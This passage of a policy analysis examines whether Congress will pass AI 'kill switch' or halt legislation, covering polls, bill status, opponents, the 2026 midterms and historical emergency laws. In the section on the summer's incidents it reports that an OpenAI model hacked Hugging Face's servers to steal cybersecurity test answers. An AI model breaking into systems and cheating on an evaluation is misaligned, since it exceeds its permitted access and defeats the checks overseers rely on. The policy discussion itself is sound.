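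But voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the tech industry to do it, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Both House halt bills would give the power to order a halt to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire. A pollster could test how much the president's role affects support by asking half the respondents about a halt ordered by "the government" and the other half about one ordered by "the president."

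Few voters seem to have treated AI as a priority, at least before the summer. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A member of Congress risks few votes by ignoring an issue that so few voters prioritize.

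Even large majorities often fail to get what they want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did afterward. When about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. That average covers many subjects, so it is a rough guide to AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that a law will pass because it polls well.

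### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced in the House; revisions under discussion |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan House group | Discussion draft |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Blocked on the Senate floor on September 16 |
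| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Not passed by either chamber |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Recently introduced in the Senate |

Any of these bills that has not become law will lapse when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it has to go back through committee. Mitt Romney's 2024 bill lapsed this way in January 2025, the same month he left the Senate.

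Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to try again because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18. Broadband Breakfast describes that as the party's fourth-ranking post in the House.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill that would require AI companies to have a kill switch but leave it under the companies' control, according to Everett and Gold. He asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which is the fastest route but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

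One objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote, but Kennedy himself told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything about AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). They would probably put up more resistance to a bill that gave the government control of the switch.

### Supporters and opponents

When Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, four advocacy groups endorsed it: ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Lieu's office. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China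 would gain from it.

The administration forced two Anthropic models offline in June, so it does not object to every halt. It may prefer the loosely defined power it already has to a new one subject to deadlines and court review.

In June, days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of unsafe models. On September 12 he said that the industry must slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Neither position commits a company to supporting a bill that would let Homeland Security turn off its main product.

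In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter in July. In a commentary on it, the blogger thezvi stressed that preparing an option to pause is different from pausing. Of these positions, thezvi's is closest to the case for a standby law.

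Paul objected mainly to the process. He said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, without a debate or testimony from people who work in it. Bolt (2026) agreed with him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. This is a good argument against passing Kennedy's bill by unanimous consent, and an even better one for holding hearings now, because a Congress that waited for a disaster would have less time for them.

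Other opponents fear government overreach. The Cato Institute, for example, called an earlier proposal a prior restraint on speech. The concern about overreach applies to a narrow halt power as well as a broad one. The worry about China applies much more to a long halt of the whole American industry than to a short order against one model.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also concluded that strong AI legislation had nonetheless become much more likely.

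Transformer also noted that such legislation would still need Trump's signature. Without it, Congress would have to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally favor heavier regulation, but that both parties are divided internally. The election therefore makes a vote on a halt bill much more likely, but a law only somewhat more likely.

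### Do legislatures act only after disasters?

A rough test of Warner's rule is easy, because many of the standby laws that could serve as models for an AI halt have well-known histories.

| Law | Power | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act (1917) | Controlling foreign transactions | The United States had entered World War I |
| Taft-Hartley Act (1947) | Stopping strikes for up to 80 days | A wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946 |
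| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Suspending nuclear licenses | No accident at a private nuclear plant, because none existed |
| Federal Aviation Act (1958) | Emergency aviation orders | Air collisions, including one in 1956 that killed 128 people |
| Coal Mine Health and Safety Act (1969) | Closing dangerous mines | A 1968 explosion that killed 78 miners |
| IEEPA (1977) | Blocking foreign transactions | No disaster; Congress was limiting older powers |
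| Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act (2000) | Declaring health emergencies | No major epidemic, but fears of bioterrorism |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Making emergency regulations | Fuel protests, floods, a livestock epidemic and the September 11 attacks |
| PREP Act (2005) | Protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits | Fears of bird flu, but no American outbreak |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Seizing failing financial companies | The 2008 financial crisis |
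| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring export licenses | No disaster, but concern about China |

Six of these 11 laws followed a war, a disaster or a crisis, and five did not. The list is not a random sample, and some of the classifications are debatable, because something bad happens in most years and so almost any law can be said to follow a disaster. For example, Congress passed the PREP Act four months after Hurricane Katrina, which had nothing to do with flu but had embarrassed the government over its lack of preparation.

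The laws passed in calmer times had other advantages that helped them pass. The Atomic Energy Act let private companies into an industry the government had monopolized, and the PREP Act gave drug companies legal protection. IEEPA gave presidents narrower peacetime powers than they had been using. The PREP Act and the Export Control Reform Act passed as parts of much larger defense bills.

Congress has also passed at least one AI law without a catastrophe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove sexual images published without consent. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics. However, the harm was familiar and had identifiable victims, neither of which is true of a future loss of control over AI.

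A disaster does not guarantee that a law will pass. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About 90 percent of Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers, but the proposal failed in the Senate in April 2013, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

### Were the summer's incidents enough?

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 is the best candidate so far for Warner's "holy heck moment." According to *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The hack alarmed people who understood what the model had done, but stolen test answers are much less shocking to the public than a mine explosion.

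The hack brought attention to the AI Kill Switch Act, but the sponsors had apparently already drafted the bill. Klaassen and Frazier connect the summer's incidents with public support for a pause. But the Verasight poll had found strong support a year earlier, so the incidents may have drawn attention to the issue more than they changed opinions.

It is too early to conclude that the Hugging Face hack had no effect on Congress. The 1969 coal law came 13 months after the explosion that prompted it, Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the 1958 aviation law almost 26 months after the collision over the Grand Canyon. With a similar delay after the hack, an AI law would come between August 2027 and September 2028. A new incident could bring a law sooner, or the hack could fade from memory.

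### Possible routes to passage

The annual defense bill is an obvious place to put a halt power, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. But lawmakers can still keep disputed measures out of it, as they did in late 2025 when the White House tried to use the bill to block state AI laws (Axios *AI+ Government*, 2025). The Senate had already rejected a similar ban by 99 to 1 that July (Lee, 2025, *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*). Attaching a halt power would require support from leaders in both parties.

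Congress could also offer the limits on state AI laws that many companies want in exchange for a federal halt power. The FRONTIER Act began as such a trade. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But a November 19 summary from Trahan's office described an approach in which stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than Congress.

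That change makes the trade easier for Democrats to accept but gives companies much less, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. A compromise might block state rules only on subjects the federal law covers, and only for a few years. The June draft of the bill would have done much the same for three years. In the AIPI poll, only 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules. Some of that half might accept a strong enough federal law in place of state rules.

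Presenting the law as a limit on powers that officials already claim may be more promising. Congress did this with IEEPA in 1977, and the June order to Anthropic gives it a similar reason to act now. The law could win support from people who fear rogue AI, by creating a clear power to stop it, and from people who fear the government, by requiring findings, deadlines and court review. The main obstacle is that the president would have to sign a bill that reduces his own discretion.
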